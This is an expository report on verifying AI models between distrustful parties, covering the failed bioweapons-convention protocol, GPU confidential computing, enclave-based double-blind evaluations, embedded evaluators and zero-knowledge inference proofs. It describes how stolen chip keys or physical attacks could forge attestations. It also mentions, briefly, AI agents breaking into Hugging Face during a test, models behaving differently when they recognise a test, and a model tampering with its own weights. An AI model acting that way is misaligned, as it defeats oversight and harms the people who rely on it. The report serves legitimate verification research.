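Mahley's first objection was that the protocol would not catch cheats. The chemicals needed for chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants, but almost any biological facility of some size could produce biological weapons. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, and perhaps tens of thousands. At seven random visits a year, inspectors would need more than 140 years to visit 1,000 sites once each. They would also visit only declared sites, mostly in countries that were unlikely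 to be making weapons.

He then turned to biodefence, where the United States had the largest declared programme of any country in the talks and so the most to lose from disclosure. Two weeks earlier he had told Congress that detailed public declarations could give an attacker a "roadmap" of American vulnerabilities (International Information Programs, *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). He argued that complete declarations would expose too much, but that allowing exemptions would leave room to hide a weapons programme.

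Mahley also argued that inspections could expose the trade secrets of drug and biotechnology companies. A plant's total capacity could reveal the size of its market, and an ordinary-looking arrangement of equipment could show how it kept costs down. A competitor who learned this might avoid years of expensive research. The draft allowed companies to protect their secrets, but Mahley thought they would have to hide so much that they might look guilty. A rival or a hostile government could then falsely accuse a company, which could disprove the accusation only by revealing its secrets.

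This is a good argument about the limits of managed access, but it comes from a government, not from the companies. Mahley did not name a company that had objected in either speech, or cite a trial visit in which inspectors had learned a secret. The chemical industry had faced similar risks and accepted inspections anyway. Some countries had little sympathy for the companies. Mahley quoted a delegation that wanted to delete every reference to confidential business information because only "a few advanced countries" cared about it.

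### Whether secrecy sank the protocol

Mahley said that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not give useful, accurate or complete information. His statement suggests that secrecy was not Washington's decisive objection to the draft. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, no available inspection could reach $\tau_{\min}$, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, so stronger protection for secrets would not have rescued the draft.

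This pessimism has technical support. Ward (2004) writes in *The BWC Protocol* that a single room of ordinary equipment could produce enough of an organism for a devastating attack. A state would not need a stockpile, because it could take over a legitimate factory and grow the organism within days. Ward was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, so he had an interest in defending its record, but the biological problem does not depend on his account of the talks.

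Secrecy may still have weakened the draft that the United States later called too weak. Mahley acknowledged that the draft's biodefence provisions included several American demands. Ward says that the United States accepted random visits as a way to increase openness but not to verify declarations. Pearson and colleagues consider the limits on access a reasonable compromise, but a host that controls what visitors see can also hide a violation.

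Changes of president also affected the American position. In 1991 the United States blocked negotiations because it thought compliance could not be verified. The Clinton administration shared that doubt but joined the talks because it thought more openness could still deter violations. The George W. Bush administration rejected the resulting protocol. The biology had not changed enough to explain these reversals. James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, told Congress in 2001 that the protocol would improve American security despite its flaws.

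Ward argues that the talks would have failed even without the American rejection, because other governments wanted a different agreement or no agreement at all. Russia wanted to set quantities of dangerous organisms that states could hold without suspicion, and it opposed investigations of unusual disease outbreaks. Iran and China wanted to loosen export controls. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on grounds of national security. American officials suspected Russia, China and Iran of having biological weapons programmes. If they were right about a country, the secret it was keeping was the violation that inspections were meant to find, so no effective inspection could have protected that secret.

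Over 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks backed Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision in July 2001, according to *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* by Pearson, Dando and Sims, who supported the draft. But the talks required consensus, so a few governments could block it. In May, China, Pakistan and Iran had joined other states in asking to return to the older draft. It is unknown whether they would have given way, because the United States rejected both Tóth's draft and further work on such a protocol, as Rissanen (2001) reported in *United States Rejects Protocol*.

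The convention still has no inspectors. In 2022 its members set up a working group on strengthening it, and the group's seven topics include compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The group was still revising its draft final report in August 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Dando and Whitby (2025) consider rapid progress unlikely, but they expect that any serious attempt will again need declarations, visits and inspections.

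## Confidential computing on Nvidia's data-centre chips

A program that examines an AI model would probably have to run on the host's own machine. Confidential computing is an attempt to make that machine trustworthy. The program runs in an enclave, an isolated part of the hardware that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter, and the chip signs a statement of which program it is running. Intel and AMD offer this feature on ordinary processors. Nvidia, which makes the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do much of the world's AI computing, introduced it with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the later Blackwell and Rubin generations.

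### How an enclave protects a model

Suppose a developer wants to run a secret model on a server that someone else operates. The developer sends the model as an encrypted file and keeps the key. The server then has to earn the key:

1. The GPU starts up through what engineers call a measured boot. It checks its built-in software piece by piece and records a hash of each piece. The main processor meanwhile sets up a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer within the computer, and encrypts its memory with keys that the operator's software never holds.
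2. The GPU opens an encrypted session with the software that controls it, which runs inside the processor's enclave.
3. The GPU signs its measurements with a private key that Nvidia fused into it at the factory and that no software can read. The processor adds a signed report of its own. A checking service compares both with a list of known good values. Nvidia runs one such service, as it explains in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.
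4. If everything matches, a program called a key broker sends the model's key to the enclave. If anyone has changed the approved software, its hash will differ and the model stays encrypted.
5. The processor decrypts the model inside its enclave and encrypts it again for the trip to the GPU. The data crosses a shared area of memory that the operator can see, but only in encrypted form.

Sources differ on whether data stays encrypted once it reaches the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe it as encrypted there. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, write that the GPU only blocks access to that memory, which would explain why computing there adds almost no overhead. The difference may not matter to a cloud customer who worries about the operator's software, but it matters more if the operator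 can take the server apart.

Verification needs one more step, because the inspector wants an answer and not just a safely running model. A standard way to get one is for the program to create a fresh signing key when it starts and to have the chip include that key's hash in the attestation. The program can then sign a result such as

$$\mathrm{Sign}\big(H(\text{weights}),\;H(\text{test}),\;\text{score},\;n\big),$$

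where $H$ is a hash function and $n$ is a random number that the verifier has just supplied. The number stops the prover from sending an old result again. The first hash ties the score to a particular model, which the verifier can look up in its register of commitments.

### What the verifier learns, and whom both sides must trust

The verifier therefore learns that a genuine chip in its protected mode ran a program with a known hash, and that the program gave a certain score to a model with a known hash. The verifier doesn't see the weights, and the prover doesn't see the test questions. Testing a secret model with secret questions requires both protections. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this kind of testing in a pilot.

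A hash shows which program ran but not whether the program is trustworthy. A program that secretly copied part of the weights into its answer would still pass attestation. Both sides therefore have to read the source code, build the program themselves and check that they get the same hash. They also have to agree on how much information the answer may contain. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that its design does not cover flaws in the application, or the network and storage outside the enclave.

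Attestation also usually happens only once, at startup, so an inspector who wanted to know what a machine was doing in its third month would have to request it again. The model tested may also differ from the one the public uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the code and weights in enclaves and checking that they are the same in evaluation as in training or deployment. This would solve the problem, but it would require confidential mode on every chip that serves the model, rather than only on the few used for the test. The developer would then bear the overhead permanently and across its whole business.

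Both sides must trust Nvidia, which makes the GPU, writes its firmware and certifies its key. They must also trust Intel or AMD, whichever makes the processor, because a weak processor enclave can expose a model on its way to a secure GPU. Neither side can verify the hardware from its attestation reports alone, because a compromised chip could sign a false one.

### What it costs to run a language model this way

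Confidential computing hardly slows down the GPU itself. On a B300, a Blackwell chip, Yin and Wang found that multiplying large matrices, which is the bulk of the work in a language model, ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The delays come from moving data between the CPU and the GPU.

Asad and Grunseid measured how long the processor takes to hand the GPU a single job. It took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, about 12 more. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each step can involve many jobs, so the delay per step is roughly

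$$\Delta t \approx N \times 12\ \mu\text{s},$$

where $N$ is the number of jobs. They then ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on one B200 with eight requests at a time. Each step took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 in confidential mode. The difference of 2.28 milliseconds fits the roughly 185 jobs that the software submits at each step, and it cut output by a third.

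The software can avoid most of this loss by bundling its jobs and submitting them together. In a synthetic test with 181 jobs per step, confidential mode took 2.41 times as long as normal mode when jobs were submitted one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when they were bundled. Serving more requests at once helps too, because they share the same fixed delay.

This is why published figures for the slowdown vary so much. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla tested two models on a single H100 in Google's cloud. All percentages below, including those converted from the Mozilla team's figures, are losses relative to normal speed.

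| Test | Chips | Model | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, adapted software | Qwen2.5-72B | about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
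| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7 | about 3% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, standard software | Qwen3.6-27B | 13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, standard software | Gemma-4-26B | 28% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, adapted software | Qwen3.5-397B | 1–7.5% |

Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance with confidential computing. Its own results average about 96%, but the company adapted the software first. On its product page, Nvidia also promises that customers can move any model into an enclave without changing the model's code. That may be true, but a customer who moves a model without adapting the software could lose a third of the output.

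The loss of output also depends on the length of the answer. With MiniMax-M2.7, a model of 229 billion parameters, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14% when answers were 256 tokens long and only 1% at 2,048 tokens. Their eight GPUs had to exchange a lot of encrypted data while reading each question, and a longer answer spread that overhead over more output.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found the largest performance loss on an H100 with Llama-3.1-8B and almost none with Llama-3.1-70B. Wang and colleagues later found the opposite pattern, with a larger loss for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B than for a 7-billion-parameter model. The two results may be compatible, because Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token. It therefore does less work per token than the 7-billion-parameter model, so a fixed delay takes up a larger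 share of its processing time.

Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs during a limited period of access to the hardware, so the exact percentages may not hold up, but their explanation probably will. The popular serving program vLLM normally saves about 3 milliseconds per step by copying results while it prepares the next step. In confidential mode the copies have to queue, and the same technique adds about 4 milliseconds. Switching it off in confidential mode raised one model's output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 without confidential mode.

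Loading a model is much slower than running it. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped models in and out of one H100 and got 45–70% more output with confidential mode off, which means that confidential mode reduced output by 31–41%. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with vLLM's standard loader and 8.4 seconds with a purpose-built loader they wrote. An inspector who loads one model and tests it all day could accept either loading time.

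Even the worst of these losses is acceptable for a one-off test, but they matter more in training. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that each training step took 13% longer in confidential mode for a 41-billion-parameter model and 11% longer for a model of a different design with about 43 billion parameters. If those figures held at scale, a state that trained on 100,000 chips in confidential mode would lose the work of 10,000 to 12,000 of them. Better software would not help much, because the loss comes from encrypting the data that GPUs exchange. Steps took 24% longer with a less precise number format that developers use to speed up training.

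Those figures may not hold at scale, because all eight chips were in one server. Data moving between servers normally passes straight from a GPU to the network card, but confidential mode blocks that route on these systems and sends the data through the CPUs instead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of this detour, which data would take constantly in a large training run.

### From one chip to a rack of 72

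The first version of the feature protected only one GPU at a time, far too little for a leading model. Hopper GPUs support larger jobs through a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives a single customer all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. This mode protects the links between the GPUs by keeping other customers off them rather than by encrypting them. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes still listed Blackwell support for single GPUs only.

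By July 2026 Nvidia had removed that limit and supported up to eight GPUs together on its B200 and B300 servers, with encrypted links between them. Asad and Grunseid ran and trained models on all eight. An operator can also split a B300 server into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs for different customers. Yin and Wang ran two groups of two at the same time, and each group could see only its own GPUs.

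But Yin and Wang also found a gap in the evidence. Software on the host decides which GPUs belong together and sets the routes between them. A customer can verify the GPUs and the processor, but not this software or the routes. They advise platforms to disclose this dependence on the host. In an inspection, the party under suspicion would control the host.

Nvidia says its Rubin generation extends protection to a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, whose 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and internal connections form one protected unit. The company promises nearly normal speed, but its product page gives no separate measurements for Rubin. A run on 7,200 GPUs, about the scale Baker and colleagues have in mind, would fill 100 such racks. Each rack would have its own attestation, and the verifier would still need some assurance about the cables between them.

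On 21 October 2026 Nvidia also announced Confidential Bare Metal for the Grace Blackwell systems that customers already own, according to the cloud company Super Protocol (2026). This variant does not use a confidential virtual machine, and the customer has to build and secure the server's entire operating system and software. This gives a developer full control of the machine, but a verifier would have to examine much more code before trusting a signed result.

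### Who uses it

Companies have started to rely on confidential computing to protect valuable models. According to Nvidia, SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, uses Blackwell GPUs to protect its weights on servers that Dell supplies to other businesses. Deepgram, a speech-recognition company, uses the feature in a similar way on customers' premises. These arrangements are fairly close commercial parallels to an inspection, because the customer has the machine in its own building while the weights inside belong to someone else.

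Apple plans to use Nvidia GPUs to help expand Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone, and its aim is to protect customers' privacy. Google announced a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, but it runs on Google's own AI chips and so provides no evidence about Nvidia's. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for running Anthropic's models confidentially, but this was research rather than a service customers could buy.

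Larger installations were still mostly plans in late 2026. CoreWeave, which rents out AI servers, expected its first eight-GPU Rubin systems in the last quarter of the year. It planned to offer confidential computing on selected bare-metal machines first and extend it later.

These deployments are good evidence that the technology works as a product, but much weaker evidence that it would keep a determined government out. A business that broke into its supplier's model would risk a lawsuit and the loss of the service, so many customers have probably never tried. The speed tests don't provide evidence of security either. Asad and Grunseid assume the technology is secure and measure only its effect on speed. Wang and colleagues had switched off Secure Boot, which checks software as a machine starts, and don't claim that their setup was secure.

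### When the host is a state

In the cloud, an enclave protects the owner of a secret from the owner of the chip. During an inspection at the prover's site, the prover owns both, so it hardly needs an enclave to keep its weights in the building. The enclave would mainly protect the verifier, by keeping the prover away from the test questions and the result. The prover would therefore have the most to gain from breaking the enclave, and it would have months to work on the chip on its own premises.

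Moving the servers elsewhere would only change who is tempted to tamper with them. If they were on the verifier's territory, the secrecy of the prover's weights would depend on an enclave that the verifier could physically access.

Confidential computing is vulnerable to attackers who physically possess the hardware. University researchers with physical access to the machines have broken enclaves on both Intel and AMD processors, and have shown that a broken processor enclave can also undermine attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. Intel and AMD replied that they did not design the products to withstand such physical attacks. That answer is reasonable for cloud customers, since cloud companies guard their buildings and have little reason to attack their own servers. But it doesn't help a verifier whose opponent owns the building and can spend far more on an attack than a university.

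Forged evidence might be a worse result of such an attack than a stolen model. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state that extracted a chip's private key could fake the chip's location. A prover could likewise use a stolen key to sign an attestation report stating that an approved program had tested an approved model and found it harmless, when no test had taken place. The verifier could limit the damage by accepting signatures only from particular chips that it had sealed and counted, but it would have to notice the theft.

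Even if nobody could open the chip, a verifier would still have to trust Nvidia, which decides which signing keys count as genuine and supplies the values that a correct report should match. A government able to compel Nvidia could in principle have it certify a false key or approve altered software, and the resulting reports would pass every check. A verifier can run its own checking service, but it still relies on Nvidia to confirm that a key belongs to a real chip. The United States has legal power over Nvidia, Intel and AMD, yet China would have to accept evidence from American chips about American compliance. Chinese distrust of Nvidia is already public.

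Baker and colleagues consider on-chip security features potentially the most precise of their six approaches to verification, but they list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with this approach. They call for designs that anyone can examine, protection against physical tampering, and ways to scan a finished chip and compare it with its design. Chipmakers would then have to build these features into their leading products, and states might have to replace insecure chips already in use, all of which would take years and a great deal of money.

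Physical security could make up for some of what the chips lack. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access for inspectors can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. If both sides sealed the servers and watched them on camera, the prover would find it much harder to attack the hardware unnoticed. This would bring foreign inspectors back into the data centre, though they could watch a locked cabinet without seeing inside it. Both sides would still have to trust the chipmaker, so for now confidential computing best suits parties that already do, such as an AI company and its own government, or two allies.

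## The UK AI Security Institute's pilot: testing a secret model with secret questions

In 2024, the AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tried using an enclave to test a model when each side had information to keep secret. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, ran the pilot with them.

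### Why neither side will hand over its secret

Outside evaluators usually test a commercial model over the internet, so their questions reach the developer's servers as plain text. The developer can promise not to keep them, but the evaluator has no way to check. Even an honest developer may accidentally include them in its training data, which makes the score unreliable. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research as strong evidence that test questions had leaked into about half of 31 models.

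The evaluator could keep its questions secret by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the weights. Developers have strong reason to guard those weights, since the most advanced commercial models had cost tens of millions of dollars each to train by 2024, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). As far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has ever received a leading model's weights just to keep its questions secret.

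A company and an evaluator can often settle for a contract because both will want to work together again, but rival states would have no court to enforce one.

### The 2024 pilot

The pilot used public stand-ins for the secret model and the secret questions, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. Anthropic contributed GPT-2, an old public model, instead of one of its own, and the institute contributed five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions. Each side kept its contribution on its own small cluster, along with a mock version, an invented model or dataset in the same format. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud, using OpenMined's PySyft software.

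The test then went through five steps:

1. One side requested a connection between the two clusters and the enclave, and both sides approved it and opened their firewalls.
2. A researcher studied the mock versions, wrote the test code and submitted it with rules on what could go in, what could come out and how the code could run.
3. The institute and Anthropic each reviewed the code and the rules and signed them. They could also check the enclave's attestation, using services run by Nvidia and Microsoft.
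4. The researcher started the test, and both clusters sent their real contributions to the enclave in encrypted form.
5. The enclave returned the result to the researcher who had started the test, erased everything else and shut down.

The approvals therefore came before any secrets were transferred, and neither side had to show the other its weights or questions. But the outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2 but would not be with a current commercial model.

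The pilot took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with all the participants on one call. The computers needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the data, run the test and deliver the result. People spent the other 96% of the time agreeing on what to run. Participants found the process too technical, and some wanted a simple sign that all was well, like the padlock in a web browser. Trask and colleagues report no security failure, but they warn that in a larger cluster the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about the model.

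GPT-2 was far from a frontier model. OpenAI released it in 2019, and its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is more than 600 times larger and would not fit on a single H100. An evaluator can also learn almost nothing about what a model knows from five questions. The pilot was a rehearsal of the procedure, and OpenMined has since acknowledged that the pilot did not protect any real secrets.

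### A real secret in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside groups test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used questions that no model had ever processed, from a safety test called AILuminate. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

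The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its test. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

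The model was the fastest and cheapest in its family and ran on one H100. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* dates from July 2025, so Google's description of the model as "frontier class" is generous. The method has protected a real commercial secret, but as of December 2026 there seems to be no published case of its use on a leading model. Trask and colleagues name large clusters of connected enclaves as their next step.

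The 2026 design also tries to hide the architecture. The developer may black out parts of its code, and a program checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. For example, a function that adds two arrays of numbers can go on the list because it has no way to send data anywhere. The evaluator can then accept code it can't read, because that code can't send the evaluator's questions out of the enclave.

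The test fell short of this design. Gemini relies on Google's own private functions, and replacing them all with public ones would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the list. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code and get the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys.

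Google's multiple roles were a bigger problem. An enclave's guarantee assumes that the computer's owner and the chipmaker will not collude against the user. Here Google owned the computer and the model, and its services also signed and verified the attestation report. That may be acceptable for a test Google volunteered for, but in an arms control inspection it would be like letting the host both supply and certify the instrument.

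AVERI also received the model's full answers, which reveal more about the model than a score does. An evaluator with enough answers could train an imitation of the model, so an agreement would have to limit how many the evaluator receives.

### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

The hash in an enclave's signed result can also show that customers get the tested model, if the machines serving them attest to the same hash. Trask and colleagues don't describe such a comparison in the Gemini tests.

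Some commercial services already have the deployment half of this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Confidential AI Inferencing, which runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). All three matter because the same weights can behave quite differently with other instructions or without a safety filter. A register of tested models should therefore hold a separate hash for each, so that a verifier can see which one has changed.

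But developers change their models all the time, and even a trivial change breaks the match. Suppose a developer tests a model with 16-bit weights and then rounds them to 8 bits to cut running costs. The model may behave almost identically, but it will no longer match the register. A few hours of extra training to correct a fault would also break the match, as would storing the weights in a different order.

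For routine changes, an enclave could make the conversion itself and sign a record of it:

$$\mathrm{Sign}\big(H(\text{old weights}),\;H(\text{conversion program}),\;H(\text{new weights})\big).$$

A verifier who had approved the conversion program could then trace the deployed model back to the tested one without seeing either. This would work for rounding or reordering weights, where both sides can agree in advance that the change is minor, but not for further training. A rule that allowed small changes to the weights wouldn't solve this, because a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards while barely changing the weights. After further training, the developer would have to repeat the test, which is one reason the half-hour of approvals matters.

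The hash also has to keep matching while the model runs. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its own weights or surroundings, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. That would require continuous measurement rather than a single attestation at startup.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to a very different kind of outside checking, in which evaluators get roughly the same access to its models as employees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Instead, evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

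The fullest published terms cover METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may object to a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Other evaluators get less:

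| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None yet |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 | METR |

These terms resulted from a dispute over secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing their trade secrets. A person familiar with earlier reviews told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

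OpenAI has moved more slowly. It signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. The agreed scope also matters, as an earlier review shows. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI let outside investigators spend six days on its premises. According to MINT Research, the review's scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

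Contact between staff and evaluators can also lead to disputes. CNBC reported in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI denies this.

Evaluators working inside the company can investigate much more than they could through an enclave. They can ask why a model misbehaved, read training records and find out which models the company uses internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the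 argument, but the point about timing is hard to dispute. An evaluator with access to deployment systems could also check that customers are using the model that was tested.

The secrets are less safe, though, because evaluators remember what they read. The company relies on contracts and the evaluators' good faith, much as a chemical plant relies on inspectors' secrecy agreements. The arrangement also doesn't protect the evaluator's questions if they run on the company's machines. Anthropic chose METR, whereas a state would be inspected by people chosen by a rival or an international body. If Anthropic won't show its architecture even to an evaluator it picked, it's hard to imagine the United States or China letting the other's experts work inside one of its AI companies.

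### What a secure test can't show

An enclave can prove that a certain model got a certain score, but somebody still has to decide whether the score is meaningful. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction for treaties. Even if inspectors can confirm that a model scored below an agreed limit, a separate analysis has to show that models below the limit are safe enough.

At present that analysis is weak. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to be sure that test results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The Gemini tests checked how the model responded to harmful requests, which seems narrower than testing for dangerous ability, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may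 still be able to.

Secrecy makes it harder to find out what a model can do. Evaluators often have to try many approaches and adjust them after each answer. When both sides must approve the code before it runs, every adjustment that needs new code also needs another round of approval. Evaluators may therefore give up too early and report a score that understates the model's abilities.

Secret questions are also hard for anyone else to judge. A state whose model failed a rival's test could not tell whether the model was dangerous or the test was badly designed, and it might suspect the rival had written a test no model could pass. The evaluator could commit to the questions beforehand and show them to a neutral expert if the result was disputed, but the expert would then have to keep them secret too.

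## FlashProve: proving which model answered without showing its weights

In the enclave tests, both sides relied on a chip to report correctly which program and model it was running. A zero-knowledge proof can show which model gave an answer without relying on any chip. The prover sends a file with the answer, and the verifier checks the mathematics in that file on an ordinary computer. This would greatly help two states that distrust each other's chips, because neither would have to trust the hardware's maker or its guards.

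For years such proofs were far too slow for large models. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces them for a model with 400 billion parameters. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, reports that Anthropic had publicly promised such a prototype. The account also describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. In a post quoted in Clubic's *Anthropic développe un système pour prouver l’identité des modèles d’IA*, Anthropic calls FlashProve intermediate progress, not a finished research programme.

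### Turning an answer into an equation

The prover first publishes a commitment $C$ to its weights $W$. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it then has to prove that it knows weights for which

$$\mathrm{Commit}(W)=C\quad\text{and}\quad F(W,x)=y,$$

where $F$ stands for the whole calculation that the model performs. The verifier knows $C$, $x$ and $y$ but not $W$. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) lists four properties that the proof should have: the verifier accepts it if the prover is honest, nobody can forge it, it reveals nothing beyond the claim, and checking it takes much less work than the original calculation. Cryptographers call such a proof a zkSNARK.

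A plain hash would be enough to fix the weights, but the verifier would need the whole file to use it in a calculation, so FlashProve needs a more flexible kind of commitment. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains how one works in a similar system of the same name, from the same month. Both systems lengthen the list of weights with an error-correcting code, like the one that lets a scratched CD play, so that changing a single weight changes a large share of the longer list. They then hash the entries in groups, hash those hashes in groups, and so on until a single hash is left. To show that an entry belongs to the list, the prover supplies it with the few hashes that connect it to the final hash. If the prover used different weights, its list would differ in so many places that random checks would almost certainly find a difference. Sable makes 153 of these checks per proof.

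The equation $F(W,x)=y$ must hold exactly, but AI chips normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, for example, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds down each time, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A busy server may add the same numbers in a different order from one request to the next, and a single changed token can change everything the model writes afterwards. Both systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and a fixed rule for every rounding.

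They also calculate modulo a large prime, which keeps every number to a fixed size. Modulo 17, for instance, 20 and 3 count as the same number. A cheating prover could therefore swap a result for one that differs by a multiple of the prime. Sable's prime is only about $2^{31}$, so Solberg had to show for each step that the true values stay small enough to rule this out. FlashProve uses a 64-bit prime, which leaves more room for large values.

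### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a product is a sum such as

$$3\cdot 2+1\cdot 5+2\cdot 1+4\cdot 3=25,$$

where the first number in each pair is a weight and the second comes from the input. Sable uses a protocol called sumcheck, which lets the verifier confirm the total without adding up the terms. It numbers the four positions in binary (00, 01, 10 and 11) and fits a polynomial to each list:

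$$W(a,b)=3-a-2b+4ab,\qquad X(a,b)=2-a+3b-ab.$$

Setting $a$ and $b$ to 0 or 1 gives back the original numbers. The last pair, for example, is $W(1,1)=4$ and $X(1,1)=3$. The check then runs as follows:

1. The prover claims that the total is 25. It sends $g_1(a)=11+8a-5a^2$, which is what remains of $W\cdot X$ after adding up the cases $b=0$ and $b=1$. The verifier confirms that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=11+14=25$.
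2. The verifier picks a random value for $a$, say 2, and calculates $g_1(2)=7$.
3. The prover sends $g_2(b)=b+6b^2$, which is $W\cdot X$ at $a=2$. The verifier confirms that $g_2(0)+g_2(1)=0+7=7$.
4. The verifier picks a random value for $b$, say 3, and calculates $g_2(3)=57$. It then confirms that $W(2,3)\cdot X(2,3)=19\cdot 3=57$.

Suppose the prover claims a total of 26 instead. It has to send a false polynomial, such as $11+9a-5a^2$, which passes the first check but agrees with the true one only at $a=0$. At $a=2$ it gives 9 instead of 7, so the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. It escapes detection only if the verifier picks one of the few values where the two polynomials agree. Sable draws these values from about $2^{124}$ possibilities, so such a pick is very unlikely.

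With only four terms, the verifier could compute the sum itself faster than it could check the sum this way, but doubling the length of the list adds only one round. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the verifier can check the product in 12 rounds.

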